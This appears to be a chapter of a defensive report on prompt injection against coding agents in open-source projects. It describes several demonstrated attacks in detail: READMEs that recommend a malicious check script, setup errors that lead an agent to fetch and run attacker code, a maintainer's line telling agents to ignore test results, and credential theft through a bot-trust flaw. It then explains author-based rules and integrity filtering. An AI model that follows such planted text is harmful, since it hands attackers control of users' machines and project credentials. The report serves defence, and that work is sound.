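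### A security check that ran the attacker's program

The clearest example of an attack on a visitor's agent is Friendly Fire, a demonstration that Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, published in July 2026. According to AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, they took a copy of geopy, an open-source Python library for looking up places, and added a few files to it without attacking the real project. One file was a script that appeared to run familiar code-checking tools but also launched a malicious program. They then added a short section to the README that recommended the script for finding security problems and asked people to run it before opening a pull request.

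The user asked the agent to perform security testing on the library. The agent read the README, found the project's own security check script, reviewed it, judged it safe and ran it. This gave the attacker's program control on the user's machine. Running the script looked like a sensible way to do what the user had asked, and the README contained no instruction to change the agent's task and no claim of special authority. A careful human tester might well have wanted to run it too.

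The attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex CLI with GPT-5.5. AI Now built it for Sonnet 4.6 and didn't have to adapt it for the others. Both products ran in modes where a classifier, instead of the user, approves commands that look safe. Sonnet 5 sometimes detected that the added files didn't belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 sometimes detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both models still ran the program. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the code contained prompt injections, neither model found them.

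The brief shows that these agents could fall for the attack, which worked on numerous repetitions, but it gives no success rates. The attack also requires the victim to have a bad copy of the library. AI Now argues that this is realistic because attackers have compromised popular packages before, and because a project that sends every dependency update to an agent for a security check would trigger the attack automatically. Its conclusion that the flaw can't be fixed in the model is harder to accept on this evidence. Nobody has tested the attack on every later model, and a model that stopped when it discovered a mismatched program would already have avoided some of these failures.

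### Setup notes without malicious code

Friendly Fire put a malicious program in the repository, where a scanner could in principle have found it. A few weeks earlier, *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), from Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, demonstrated an attack with no malicious program in the repository for a scanner to find. A developer copies the link to an unfamiliar project and asks Claude Code to get it running. The setup notes describe an ordinary installation, but the software will not start until it is initialised, and it prints an error naming the command to use. Claude Code runs that command as routine error recovery. The command starts a setup script that fetches a value from the attacker's server and executes it, giving the attacker control of the developer's account.

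The two researchers write that each file in the project would pass review on its own because the harmful part arrives only when the script runs. The agent had trusted the notes, then the error message, then the script, and it never saw the last thing it executed. The attacker could also replace the fetched value at any time without changing the repository, so checking the value once would not show what the script might fetch later.

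This is one demonstration with one product, and Hall and Engelbrecht don't name the model or give a success rate. The same thing would happen to a person who followed the notes by hand without reading the script, as many people do, but an agent works faster and gives the user a reason not to look. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user what a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch.

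### Maintainers who address visitors' agents

In both demonstrations an outsider controlled the text. But when the May 2026 release of jqwik, a Java testing library, told coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code, the instruction came from the legitimate maintainer. The maintainer had committed the change openly and published it through the normal process, so the release had accurate provenance, the record of where software came from and how it was built. *Protestware for coding agents* points out that any check of origin would therefore have passed it.

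Two days after the release, an automated tool proposed the update, and a user noticed the line. The user took the published package apart to confirm that it matched the source, which most people wouldn't do for a minor update to a testing tool. Claude Code flagged the instruction without following it, according to Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection*, but AI Now Institute notes that other agents did not stop it.

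The next version, 1.10.1, is a harder case. The maintainer removed the deletion instruction. The jqwik user guide now has an "Anti-AI Usage Clause", and at each test run the library prints a line that forbids AI agents to use jqwik and tells them to ignore its test results. The line is visible to people by default, and the guide explains how to hide it.

The ban is a maintainer's legitimate, openly stated wish about their own work, and an agent ought to pass it on to its user, who can decide whether to keep the library. In the second half of the line, the maintainer tells agents to ignore the test results, and an agent that did so could leave its user with broken code it had described as finished. The same author wrote both halves in the same place with the same authority, so an agent can't distinguish them by source. It has to ask whether following the text serves the person it is working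 for, and following the second half does not.

*Protestware for coding agents* lists other project text that reaches agents by similar routes: error messages, deprecation warnings, a package's README on the registry, its description, and comments in copied source files. An agent fixing a failed build reads most of these without anyone pointing it to them.

### Wikis and copies of documentation

Anyone can edit an open GitHub wiki without a maintainer's approval, so a visitor's agent may follow instructions that a stranger wrote a minute earlier. Because the wiki appears under the project's name, both the agent and its user may assume that the instructions come from the maintainers. A project that wants to keep an open wiki could leave installation steps out of it and state in the README that the wiki is not an official source of commands. This would help only the agents and people who read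 the README first.

Some services collect the documentation of many libraries and supply extracts to coding agents on request. An extract could reach the agent without the page's history, so the agent couldn't tell a maintainer's paragraph from one added last week through a stranger's pull request. The service would have to pass along that history and a version number. A correction also reaches agents that use the service only after it refreshes its copy. AI Now and 0DIN both put their text in the repository, so their results don't show how agents treat text from a wiki or one of these services.

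An attacker would first have to get the hostile paragraph into official documentation. Maintainers plausibly read documentation edits less closely than code, because a typo fix looks harmless and the project's tests seldom cover prose. The demonstrations can't confirm this, since they start with the text already in place. Even a careful reviewer could miss a harmful setup step, because reviewers usually check documentation for accuracy and clarity, and a harmful step can be clear and accurate.

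### A script to run before opening a pull request

The stranger's pull request to the date library already changed the documentation page. Suppose it also adds a new script and a sentence asking contributors to run it before they open a pull request, to catch ambiguous date formats. Many well-run projects have a line like this, and the sentence closely resembles the one in Friendly Fire.

Before the merge, Ruth and Tomasz's review agent should treat the sentence as a proposal. It can comment on whether the script is useful and the wording is clear, but it shouldn't run the script, because their workflow has a token with write access. Nobody will then have confirmed that the script works, so Ruth has to read it and try it on a machine without the project's keys. For a forty-line script, that takes perhaps a quarter of an hour, which is a lot of an evening for a small improvement, so she may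 reasonably decline the script and keep the rest.

If Ruth merges the pull request, every contributor's agent will find the sentence on the default branch. An agent preparing a pull request should then run the script, since the project requires it, and a check on the sentence's origin would correctly show that the maintainers accepted it. If Ruth read the sentence for grammar and never opened the script, contributors' agents will act on her approval of something she didn't examine. Somebody could also change the script in a later pull request without touching the documentation.

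The edit is worse if it includes no script and the new sentence instead tells contributors to run a program from an address outside the project. The pull request then contains no code and looks like a pure documentation change, and the stranger can alter the program after the merge. Ruth and Tomasz can deal with this by requiring that documented commands run only code stored in the repository or a fixed version of a published package. They would have to apply the rule to what the scripts do as well as to the sentence, because in Mozilla's demonstration the documented command ran a script in the repository and that script did the fetching.

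### Asking a person before each step

If a harmful step and a useful one can look the same, one answer is for the agent to ask the user before taking any step that comes from outside text. The user knows what they wanted from the work. Asking also works however good the model is at spotting attacks, which matters because Opus 4.8 could notice a mismatched program and run it anyway. In Friendly Fire, the agent would have asked before the script ran, and a user who only wanted a code review might have refused. The alarms that Zhu and colleagues counted often came too late for the user to refuse.

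An approval question has to be specific to be useful. In the IBM test, tagging an issue approved everything at once, and the person tagging it couldn't see all the text. A better question would name the command, show the script's contents and where it came from, and include any hidden text. Ruth can answer "Run the new date check that this first-time contributor added?", while "Allow this command?" is hardly better than the tag.

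The burden of approving an agent's actions depends on how often it asks. In the longer of the two matched runs that Zhu and colleagues describe, on keyboard firmware, the agent made 52 tool calls for a single request. Approving each one would take longer than many small fixes, and people soon stop reading the prompts. Anthropic calls this prompt fatigue. AI Now Institute cites it, along with people's tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, in arguing that human oversight isn't enough. The institute also objects that somebody who has to approve each action has lost the benefit of automation. A workflow that starts at three in the morning has to wait until a maintainer wakes up.

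AI Now therefore discourages even the more restrictive modes for people under time pressure, and advises against giving untrusted data to any agent that can execute arbitrary code. This advice is for organisations with safety-critical operations, and it may well be right for them. An open-source project that followed it could still use agents to label issues and comment on code, but not to build or test anything strangers submit.

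A small project can probably do better by having the agent ask for approval less often. The date library's own tests are already on the default branch, so an agent can run that accepted version without asking. A new script, a new dependency or a command that appears only in an issue would need approval from Ruth or Tomasz, which could stand until the script changes. That might come to one or two questions per pull request. Approval doesn't help much with a false bug report, which can lead to a bad patch without any unusual command. Designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads outside text have the same weakness, since the plan itself has to come from the issue. Visitors are less able than maintainers to answer such questions. Someone installing an unfamiliar library doesn't know which setup steps are normal for it, and may have asked the agent to install it for that reason.

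## Judging a contribution by who wrote it

A project can cut the number of approval questions by deciding beforehand whose text its agents will act on. This decision rests on author standing, meaning what the project knows about an author from the account's history and rights there. The check is easy because GitHub attaches the relevant facts to every issue and comment, and it doesn't depend on how well the model resists planted text. It also suits the known attacks, since a list of trusted authors stopped every pull request attack in GitInject, and outsiders wrote nearly all the attacks on other people's projects in the Nakibly and Babo census.

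### Author, trigger, person and permissions

Software often checks one fact about an author while its users assume it has checked another. Suppose a stranger opens an issue about two-digit years in Ruth and Tomasz's date library, and Tomasz adds a comment that mentions the coding agent. The stranger's account wrote the issue, and Tomasz's account triggered the agent. Of the two accounts, only Tomasz's has write permission. GitHub can't observe the person behind either account. Someone may have stolen Tomasz's password, and the stranger may also run ten other accounts.

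By default, Anthropic's Claude Code Action checks the permissions of the account that triggered the run. Tomasz passes the check, so the agent starts and reads the stranger's issue. The check keeps strangers from starting the agent, which helps a lot on a busy repository, but it doesn't limit whose text the agent reads once a maintainer has started it. A project that also wants to keep strangers' text away from the model has to check the author of each issue and comment separately.

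### What each label requires

The author association is the most convenient sign of standing, since it comes with the text. GitHub defines eight values, and several of them require very little:

| Label | What it takes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Owning the repository | Who is using the account |
| Member | Belonging to the organisation that owns the repository | Whether the account can change this repository |
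| Collaborator | An invitation to the repository | Which role came with the invitation |
| Contributor | One earlier commit in the repository | Whether anybody in the project knows the person |
| First-time contributor | No earlier commit in this repository | What the person has done elsewhere |
| First-timer | No earlier commit anywhere on GitHub | Whether the person has another account |
| Mannequin | Being a placeholder for a user who hasn't claimed it | Who the author was |
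| None | No association with the repository | Nearly everything |

One merged typo fix earns an account the contributor label, so a rule that lets contributors' text through to the agent would cover every issue that account files afterwards. Ruth may well accept a spelling change without thinking of it as a decision about her agent.

The labels can also be wrong. *First-contribution autolabeler*, a change to the code editor Zed, works around what its developers suspect is a GitHub bug that gives first-time contributors the label "none". Its script treats everyone as a newcomer except accounts with one of five known labels. This is the right default for a safety rule, because an account with an unexpected label is treated as a stranger. Looking up the account's role instead of its label would be better still, since such a rule is usually meant to check for write permission.

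### A check that trusted every bot

Claude Code Action looked up the account's role, but it made an exception for bots. According to *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), by the security researcher RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security, the check first looked at whether the account's name ended in the suffix that GitHub gives to apps. If it did, the account passed, whatever its permissions. RyotaK reported the flaw to Anthropic on 12 January 2026 and published it on 1 June.

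Anyone can register a GitHub App and use it to open issues and pull requests on any public repository. Anthropic's developers had apparently assumed that an app acting on a repository is one the maintainers installed there, so the action treated outsiders' apps as trusted even in projects that had not installed them. The mode that answers when someone mentions Claude also checked that the account belonged to a person, but the action's other mode, which runs a prompt from the workflow file, lacked this check.

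RyotaK demonstrated an attack on Anthropic's own workflow for triaging issues. Text in an issue got Claude to disclose credentials from the runner, which an attacker could exchange for a token with write access to the project's code, issues, pull requests and workflows. The action's own repository ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that depend on it. RyotaK doesn't say which Claude model was used, but the model's resistance to malicious instructions mattered less here than the fact that the text reached it.

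Anthropic fixed the bot exception within four days by refusing apps by default. Fixing further problems took several rounds between February and April, and RyotaK lists 1.0.94 as the release with the fixes. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 and paid $4,800 in total.

Bots need their own rule. If a person's account has write access, a maintainer granted it, but the suffix on an app's name shows only that the account is an app, not who made it or whether the project wanted it. The safest rule is to refuse all bots except those a maintainer has listed by name. This takes little effort, since most projects know which few bots they use.

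### Other people's words under a trusted name

A list of trusted bots determines which accounts may start an agent, but a trusted account can still pass on what a stranger wrote. The Discord game bot in the census did this when it filed its players' requests as issues. Bots that propose dependency updates do it when they copy the package author's release notes for the new version into a pull request. A project's own triage agent does it whenever it summarises a stranger's issue in a comment.

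GitHub can also show one person as the author of text that someone else wrote. RyotaK's second finding concerned Anthropic's example triage workflow, which let any user start the agent and gave it a token that could write to issues. An attacker who stole the token could wait for a maintainer to open an issue mentioning Claude, then edit the issue before the agent fetched it. The author check would pass because GitHub would still show the maintainer as the author. Many projects had copied the example. Anthropic's action now ignores issues and comments edited after the run begins.

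The remedy for both problems is to trust a text as much as the person who supplied its words. For edits, software can compare times, as Anthropic's now does. Bots are harder to handle because a relayed message may mix the bot's own wording with a stranger's, and GitHub records only the account. Ruth and Tomasz could have a bot mark where the quoted part begins, or treat everything from a bot that relays outside text as a stranger's.

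### Standing earned over two years

The attack on xz, a compression library that many Linux systems use, is the best-known case of a contributor earning trust in order to abuse it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the sequence from public records. Someone using the name Jia Tan first sent a harmless patch in October 2021 and kept sending good ones. Lasse Collin, who maintained xz unpaid, merged the first of them in February 2022.

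Other accounts then complained on the mailing list that patches were slow to land and urged Collin to hand over control. These accounts appear nowhere else on the internet and were probably fake. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project and mentioned his long-term mental health problems. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan was merging changes directly, and in March 2023 the account published its first release. In February 2024 it shipped a backdoor hidden in the project's binary test files. Andres Freund discovered the backdoor and disclosed it on 29 March 2024.

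In GitHub's terms, Jia Tan went from first-time contributor to contributor to member, and then gained write access. Each label was accurate at the time. A rule based on the author's status would have slowed the attacker at the start, when the patches were harmless, but not in the 14 months before the backdoor arrived, because status reflects past conduct and Jia Tan's had been good.

Most attackers won't spend two years preparing an attack, so rules based on who wrote a contribution still exclude them. But coding agents make it easier to build an honest-looking record. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who thinks people are already building realistic GitHub profiles for supply-chain attacks. This is one person's suspicion, though someone has probably thought of doing it.

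### A rule about a university's address

The University of Minnesota case shows an author rule failing in the other direction. In August 2020, researchers there deliberately sent flawed patches to the Linux kernel's developers to test whether reviewers would catch them. They later said that none of these patches had entered the kernel. In April 2021, another patch from the university looked wrong to reviewers, and the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman thought it was another deliberately flawed one. Edge (2021) reported in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* that Kroah-Hartman prepared to undo 190 earlier changes and told maintainers to reject anything from a university address by default.

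The deceptive patches were sent under false identities, according to a timeline that Cook (2021) discussed in *Re* on the kernel's mailing list, so a rule about university addresses would presumably have missed them. The rule caught people who had used their real affiliation, and another developer in the exchange pointed out that the 2021 patches had involved no deception. Even the careful re-review missed a visiting student who had sent four patches from a personal address, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

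About 80% of the re-reviewed patches were sound, which shows how far the rule had overreached. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* reports that 349 were correct, 39 needed fixing, and 47 no longer mattered or fell into other groups. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers thanked in the TAB's report for their work on the re-review.

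Still, Kroah-Hartman's rejection of changes by origin was defensible as a temporary measure during an emergency. In April he couldn't tell which of several hundred changes contained planted flaws, and leaving one in the kernel might have done far more harm than reverting good fixes. The lasting effect was on people with no connection to Minnesota. The developer Guenter Roeck wrote that he had become "much less inclined to accept minor bug fixes from people I don't know".

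### Vouching for people

A project can replace GitHub's labels, which come from past activity, with an explicit decision about whom to trust. Mitchell Hashimoto, who wrote the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool for this called Vouch in February 2026. According to the tool's description, mitchellh's *Vouch*, a project keeps a plain text file of accounts it has vouched for or denounced. When someone opens a pull request, a workflow looks them up in the file and can close the pull request if nobody has vouched for them. A collaborator adds a person by replying "vouch" to an issue or discussion comment.

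Hashimoto lets each project decide who deserves a vouch and what it earns them. "I'm not the value police for the world", he wrote in an announcement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026) records that by mid-February the tool could also check issues, and people with only the triage role could vouch by default. It also lists about 3,000 stars within two weeks of the project's creation. Stars show interest, but the description names only one adopter, Ghostty, so there is reason for some caution about how well the tool would work elsewhere.

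Vouch was made to keep out poor contributions, and two details matter if a project uses it to protect an agent. Its pull request check runs on pull_request_target, an event that public projects now have to allow explicitly. Vouch also lets bots through automatically, but its description doesn't specify which ones, so a maintainer should find out whether the exemption covers any app, as Anthropic's did.

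Vouch can also read other projects' lists, so that someone trusted in one project is trusted in the next. This helps a newcomer with a good record elsewhere, but the second project may rely on the vouch for more than the first meant by it. Ghostty's maintainers may have meant that a person writes decent code and answers questions, while another project might let that person's text steer an agent that holds its credentials. Jia Tan would have done well under such a system. Eight days before the discovery of the xz backdoor, Collin proposed listing the account as a maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel, apparently in good faith.

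In *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, rosslazer described a program that gathers every public list and gives each person a score, counting vouches from projects with many stars more heavily. The plan was to approve contributors automatically based on that score. But stars are easy to gather dishonestly, as one account in the census did by using other people's agents. A group could set up projects, star them and vouch for one another.

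Standing is also tied to a platform. Hashimoto (2026) announced around the end of April that Ghostty would leave GitHub. GitHub's labels describe accounts on GitHub, so a project that moves has to start over with its new host's records. A Vouch file can move with the code, but each entry names an account, so the project would have to work out who owns which account on the new site.

### Rules on AI-written and outside contributions

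Many projects have written rules about how a contribution was made, alongside or instead of rules about who sent it. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied the policies of 67 prominent projects and communities as of February 2026. Fourteen mainly refuse AI-generated work. The hardware emulator QEMU declines it because its copyright status is unsettled, and the operating system NetBSD requires prior written approval from its core team. Forty accept AI-assisted work under conditions. The language model program llama.cpp, for example, requires contributors to disclose it. The other thirteen, including curl, hold all contributions to the same standard whatever tools produced them.

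Yang and colleagues chose projects that had such rules, so their counts don't show how common the rules are. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions and 51% required disclosure.

These rules protect reviewers' time and a project's legal position. They do little to protect an agent, because they rely on contributors to be honest and an attacker can leave a disclosure box empty. A review agent may also have read a pull request before a maintainer closes it for breaking the policy. Rules that restrict who may submit work do reduce what agents read. The tracing project Jaeger limits how many pull requests a new contributor may have open at once. The drawing library tldraw automatically closes all pull requests from outsiders,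 a policy it describes as temporary until GitHub offers better tools.

A disclosed AI contribution also weakens the link between a contributor's reputation and the quality of their work. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) points out that a known contributor may submit work that an agent largely wrote, while a newcomer may have checked an agent's work line by line. It argues that reputation still matters but can't fully replace evidence about the particular change.

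### What newcomers lose

The case for author rules is strong when AI agents act on contributions. The rules don't rely on the model's judgment, and they work even against attacks nobody has thought of yet, because an attacker must either gain trusted status or find a flaw in the check. A maintainer with little free time can set one up in a few minutes. But the rules treat every stranger as an attacker, even though almost all strangers mean no harm.

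Open-source projects get much of their help from strangers. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the commits. Projects still need them, because long-term contributors start out as casual ones. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study in which about 30% of people whose pull requests had failed said the experience discouraged them. A project that turns most newcomers away is more likely to end up depending on whoever is left. Collin was in a similar position in 2022, with little help and one capable volunteer.

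Newcomers were already doing worse before vouching schemes appeared. Afroz and colleagues compared 294 widely used repositories in 2025 with the trend of the previous two years. One-time contributors sent 5.84% more pull requests than expected, and the share that projects merged was 18.18% lower than expected. For contributors who came back, the share was 3.45% lower. Afroz and colleagues attribute every departure from the old trend to AI, and their figures can't distinguish between newcomers sending worse work and maintainers growing warier.

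Maintainers seem reluctant to require vouching. When Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 people who work on open source, 73% said they were likely to tighten automated tests and 58% to flag risky submissions by signals such as account age, but only 39% said they were likely to require a verified identity or an endorsement. Checking account age would have caught few of the attackers in the census.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of code review about how they judge a newcomer's AI-written pull request. Respondents said they put more weight on how the newcomer takes part in the current review than on the newcomer's profile. An author rule can't use that participation, since the agent usually runs before the conversation begins. People may also behave differently from their survey answers when they have many pull requests waiting. A stranger's replies can also come from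 an agent, so good conduct in a review is weaker evidence of a person's intentions than it used to be.

How much a newcomer loses depends on what the rule controls. If it closes their pull request, as Vouch can, they lose the chance to contribute until someone notices them. If it only keeps the review agent from starting, they wait for a person, as every contributor did a few years ago. The second rule is much easier to defend, but regular contributors still get comments in minutes, while a newcomer, who probably needs them more, may wait a week.

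Sponsorship narrows the gap, because a maintainer who looks over a newcomer's pull request and starts the agent takes some responsibility for what the agent reads. With Vouch, the sponsor only has to reply to the newcomer's issue, unless the project has also closed issues to people without a vouch. Sponsorship works less well in a project with one busy maintainer, who becomes the bottleneck again.

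Graded access keeps some service for everybody. A stranger's issue might go to an agent that can only suggest a label, while the agent that runs code does so only for someone with write access. Some newer agent software grades access this way, using integrity levels based on author association. The grades should depend on how much damage the agent could do, since a wrong label takes a maintainer seconds to fix and a leaked publishing key can affect every user.

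A project can also have a person review each newcomer's first pull request. For the date library, Ruth might read the first one from any new account before the agent sees it. She would look for bugs and for anything addressed to an agent, including in the text that GitHub hides. Small libraries may get a few such pull requests a month, so she could manage it. Once she merges one, the contributor label alone shouldn't give the account more access. The next pull request can go to an agent that has no access to secrets, and she and Tomasz should still decide separately whether to give write access to someone they have worked with.

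## Filtering what an agent reads by integrity level

Author rules mostly decide who may start an agent, but an agent that a maintainer starts may still read issues and comments that strangers wrote. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub began previewing in February 2026, a maintainer describes a job in a Markdown file, and GitHub's software turns the file into a workflow that runs an agent such as Copilot or Claude. When the agent requests an item, a program between the agent and GitHub checks it and removes any content below the minimum integrity level the project has chosen.

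GitHub calls this integrity filtering. An item's rank, or integrity level, depends on who wrote it and whether someone the project trusts has accepted it, not on its wording. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, explains that maintainers have to keep retuning any filter that judges content because attackers rephrase their text, split it across fields or surround it with harmless material.

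### How the gateway removes an item

The agent's requests to GitHub go through a gateway, which holds the credentials. Suppose a triage agent in Ruth and Tomasz's date library asks for the list of open issues. The gateway fetches the list, and a component called a guard labels each issue using data GitHub returns with it, such as the author association. A reference monitor, a small program that only compares labels, checks each label against the workflow's minimum integrity level. The gateway drops the issues that fall short and passes the rest to the agent. According to GitHub's reference page on integrity filtering, the gateway logs each removal with the author's name, the tool the agent used and the reason.

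The model can't obey text it never receives, so the filter works equally well with a small model that is easily misled and a large one that isn't. But the agent isn't told that anything was removed. If it is looking for duplicates of a bug report and the earlier report came from a stranger below the minimum integrity level, it will find none and probably report that there are none. A maintainer would have to check the log or the run's summary, which counts the removals, to find out why.

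The filter covers only what the agent fetches through GitHub's tools or GitHub's command-line program. It would miss an issue title that a workflow pastes straight into its prompt, as Cline's triage workflow did, and any files that the workflow has copied onto the runner, including a stranger's AGENTS.md. Requests that the project's own setup steps make before the agent starts go through a filter that applies only the minimum level and the list of allowed repositories. This second filter ignores blocked users and labels, so a setup step could fetch an item that the agent itself could not.

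### The five levels

GitHub's reference page, as it stood in May 2026, ranks content from most to least trusted:

| Level | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Merged | A pull request that a maintainer has merged, or a commit in the history of the default branch, whoever wrote it |
| Approved | An author who is an owner, member or collaborator; a pull request from a branch in the project's own public repository; a recognised bot; an account the project lists as trusted; anything in a private repository |
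| Unapproved | An author with the contributor or first-time contributor label |
| None | An author who has never committed on GitHub, or who has no association with the repository |
| Blocked | An author on the project's block list |

A workflow's minimum integrity level lets through items at that level and above. A project can choose any of the top four levels as the minimum, but not blocked, because the gateway always removes blocked items.

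If a public repository sets no minimum integrity level, GitHub sets it to `approved`, so by default the agent doesn't read outsiders' text through the gateway. Private repositories have no minimum. This default dates from 17 March 2026, when version 0.60.0 replaced an earlier automatic lockdown, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 18 March. Public repositories that signed in through a GitHub App were exempt until version 0.62.5 came out four days later (GitHub's *Weekly Update*, 23 March 2026).

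The approved level reflects a person's standing and doesn't guarantee the right to change the project. An organisation member with no write access to the date library would still be approved there, as would a collaborator whom Ruth had invited with only the read role. The unapproved level is even looser, since it groups a person whose fix Ruth merged last year with a person who has never had anything accepted in the project. An attacker can reach it without any decision by a maintainer, because having committed to some other repository is enough to get the first-time contributor label.

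Any mistakes in GitHub's labels also carry over to the levels. Zed's developers suspected that GitHub sometimes gives first-time contributors the label "none". If that is right, a workflow whose minimum level is "unapproved" would occasionally hide newcomers' pull requests that it should admit.

### An item's effective level

The gateway starts from a base level, which it derives from the author association, whether a maintainer has merged the item, and whether the repository is private. It then applies the first of these rules that fits:

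1. If the project has blocked the author, the item is blocked.
2. If the item has a refusal label, it drops to none.
3. If the project lists the author as a trusted user, the item rises to approved, unless it is already higher.
4. If the item has an approval label, it rises to approved, unless it is already higher.
5. Otherwise, the item keeps its base level.

Refusal and approval labels are ordinary GitHub labels whose names the project chooses, such as "needs-security-review" or "safe-for-agent". GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*, a draft at version 1.14.0, requires this order of precedence. The order matters at the top of the list, where a block overrides everything and a refusal overrides any promotion. Rules 3 and 4 have the same effect, so their order doesn't matter. The gateway compares the resulting level with the workflow's minimum.

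GitHub Next's description of the calculation leaves out refusal labels but includes emoji reactions. A maintainer's thumbs-up raises an item to approved, a thumbs-down lowers it, and the thumbs-down takes precedence if an item has both. The reference page describes reactions as an optional feature, available from version 0.68.2, and leaves them out of its numbered rules. It doesn't cover an item with both a refusal label and a thumbs-up, though its statement that refusal "overrides any promotion" suggests that the label takes precedence.

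The sources also differ slightly on what a thumbs-down does. GitHub Next describes it as a cap on the item's level, while the reference page describes it as setting the level to a value the project can configure. If Ruth configured that value as unapproved and then gave a thumbs-down to an issue at none, a cap would leave the issue at none, but setting the level would raise it to unapproved. A project that changes the value from its default of none should test this on a harmless issue.

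### Four items from the date library

Suppose Ruth and Tomasz use the block list and both kinds of label. The table shows how the rules treat four items, and whether an agent could read each one with a minimum of approved or of none:

| Item | Base level | Rule that applies | Effective level | Minimum approved | Minimum none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's pull request on two-digit years, with no labels | Unapproved | No promotion or refusal | Unapproved | Hidden | Visible |
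| A bug report from a user with no association, to which Ruth has added the approval label | None | Approval label | Approved | Visible | Visible |
| Tomasz's own issue about a possible security flaw, with the refusal label | Approved | Refusal label | None | Hidden | Visible |
| An old typo fix that Ruth merged, from an account that later posted spam and is now on the block list | Merged | Blocked author | Blocked | Hidden | Hidden |

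The refusal label does not keep Tomasz's issue away from every agent, because an agent with a minimum of none still reads items at none. The specification includes a test that confirms this. The block list does apply to every agent, but it covers every item from an account, including work that the project was happy to accept.

Ruth and Tomasz could let their agent read the stranger's pull request by adding an approval label to it or listing the stranger as a trusted user. The label raises the integrity level of that one pull request, while the listing raises the level of everything the account writes from then on. Their choice of label also depends on what a maintainer has checked before adding it.

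By default, the review agent can't see a stranger's pull request, even though maintainers run the agent to review outsiders' work. GitHub Next recommends a minimum integrity level of `merged` for code review agents, which should "only reason about trusted code". That suits an agent that looks for problems in code the project has already accepted. An agent with that setting couldn't fetch a pending pull request through the gateway, so a project that wants outside contributions reviewed has to set a lower minimum or have a person look at each one first.

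### Biba's integrity rules

The filter applies an old idea from military computing. Early security models focused on secrecy. They kept users from reading files above their clearance and from copying secrets into less classified files. In 1977, Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation published a model that reversed these rules to protect integrity. Under Biba's strict policy, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself, because bad data could corrupt its work. It also may not write to more trustworthy data, which it could corrupt.

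Biba also described a looser policy, the low-water mark. A program may read anything, but its integrity level falls to that of the least trustworthy data it has read, and from then on it can write only at that level or below. GitHub's filter resembles the strict policy, because the agent's minimum stays fixed and the gateway withholds anything below it.

Both policies rank everything on a scale that a central authority controls. Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov introduced decentralised information flow control in 1997 so that each owner could label their own data and relax those labels when necessary. GitHub Next describes integrity filtering as a layer on top of this approach. Every item and every agent carries two labels, each a set of tags. Secrecy tags record which private sources the data came from, and integrity tags record how much the project trusts it.

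GitHub Next gives one rule for reading and one for writing:

| Action | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads an item | All the item's secrecy tags must be among the agent's | The item must have all the agent's integrity tags |
| The agent writes to a destination | The destination must have all the agent's secrecy tags | All the destination's integrity tags must be among the agent's |

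For this comparison to match the ranking, an item needs the tags of its own level and of every level below it. Ruth's comment in the date library would have the tags unapproved and approved, the stranger's pull request only unapproved, and a commit on the default branch unapproved, approved and merged. An agent with a minimum of approved requires unapproved and approved, so it can read the comment and the commit but not the pull request. If the maintainers lower the minimum to unapproved, the agent can read all three, but under the writing rule it can't write to the default branch, because the branch has tags that the agent lacks. Only an agent with a minimum of merged has all the branch's tags, so a stranger's text could not reach the accepted code through an agent.

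The secrecy rule works in the opposite direction. Suppose Ruth and Tomasz also keep a private repository of notes on unfixed security flaws. An agent needs that repository's secrecy tag to read the notes. With the tag, it can't write to a public issue, because the issue doesn't have the tag. This applies even if the agent's comment contains nothing from the notes.

The reference monitor only checks whether one set contains another, so it can enforce all of this without any information about what the tags mean. Only the guard needs code specific to GitHub. To add a new source, such as a bug tracker on another platform, GitHub would write a new guard without changing the monitor. The monitor is small enough to check easily for mistakes, but its decisions can still be wrong if the guard's labels are wrong.

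### How FIDES handles untrusted text

GitHub Next notes that FIDES, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, takes a similar approach to agent security. Both attach secrecy and integrity labels to data and have ordinary software enforce the rules instead of the model. The main difference is that FIDES tracks labels inside the agent as it works, so the agent can use untrusted text without the main model reading it.

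When a tool returns a stranger's text, FIDES can store it in a variable that the main model can pass to another tool unread. If the task depends on something in the text, a separate model with no tools can read it and answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. If the main model reads the text directly, the trust level of its whole context falls, much as in Biba's low-water-mark policy. FIDES then blocks any action that requires a trusted context.

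Until Ruth labels the bug report about "3 March 49", GitHub's default hides it from the agent. With FIDES, the separate model could read the report and choose one of the project's six issue labels, and the main agent could apply that label. A hostile report could end up with the wrong label but couldn't make the main agent run a command. This works for triage because the separate model only has to return a very short answer. A coding agent needs the report's details to fix the bug, and a yes or no would discard most of them. If the agent reads the whole report, its trust level falls, which limits what it can do afterwards, so a person would probably have to approve the patch.

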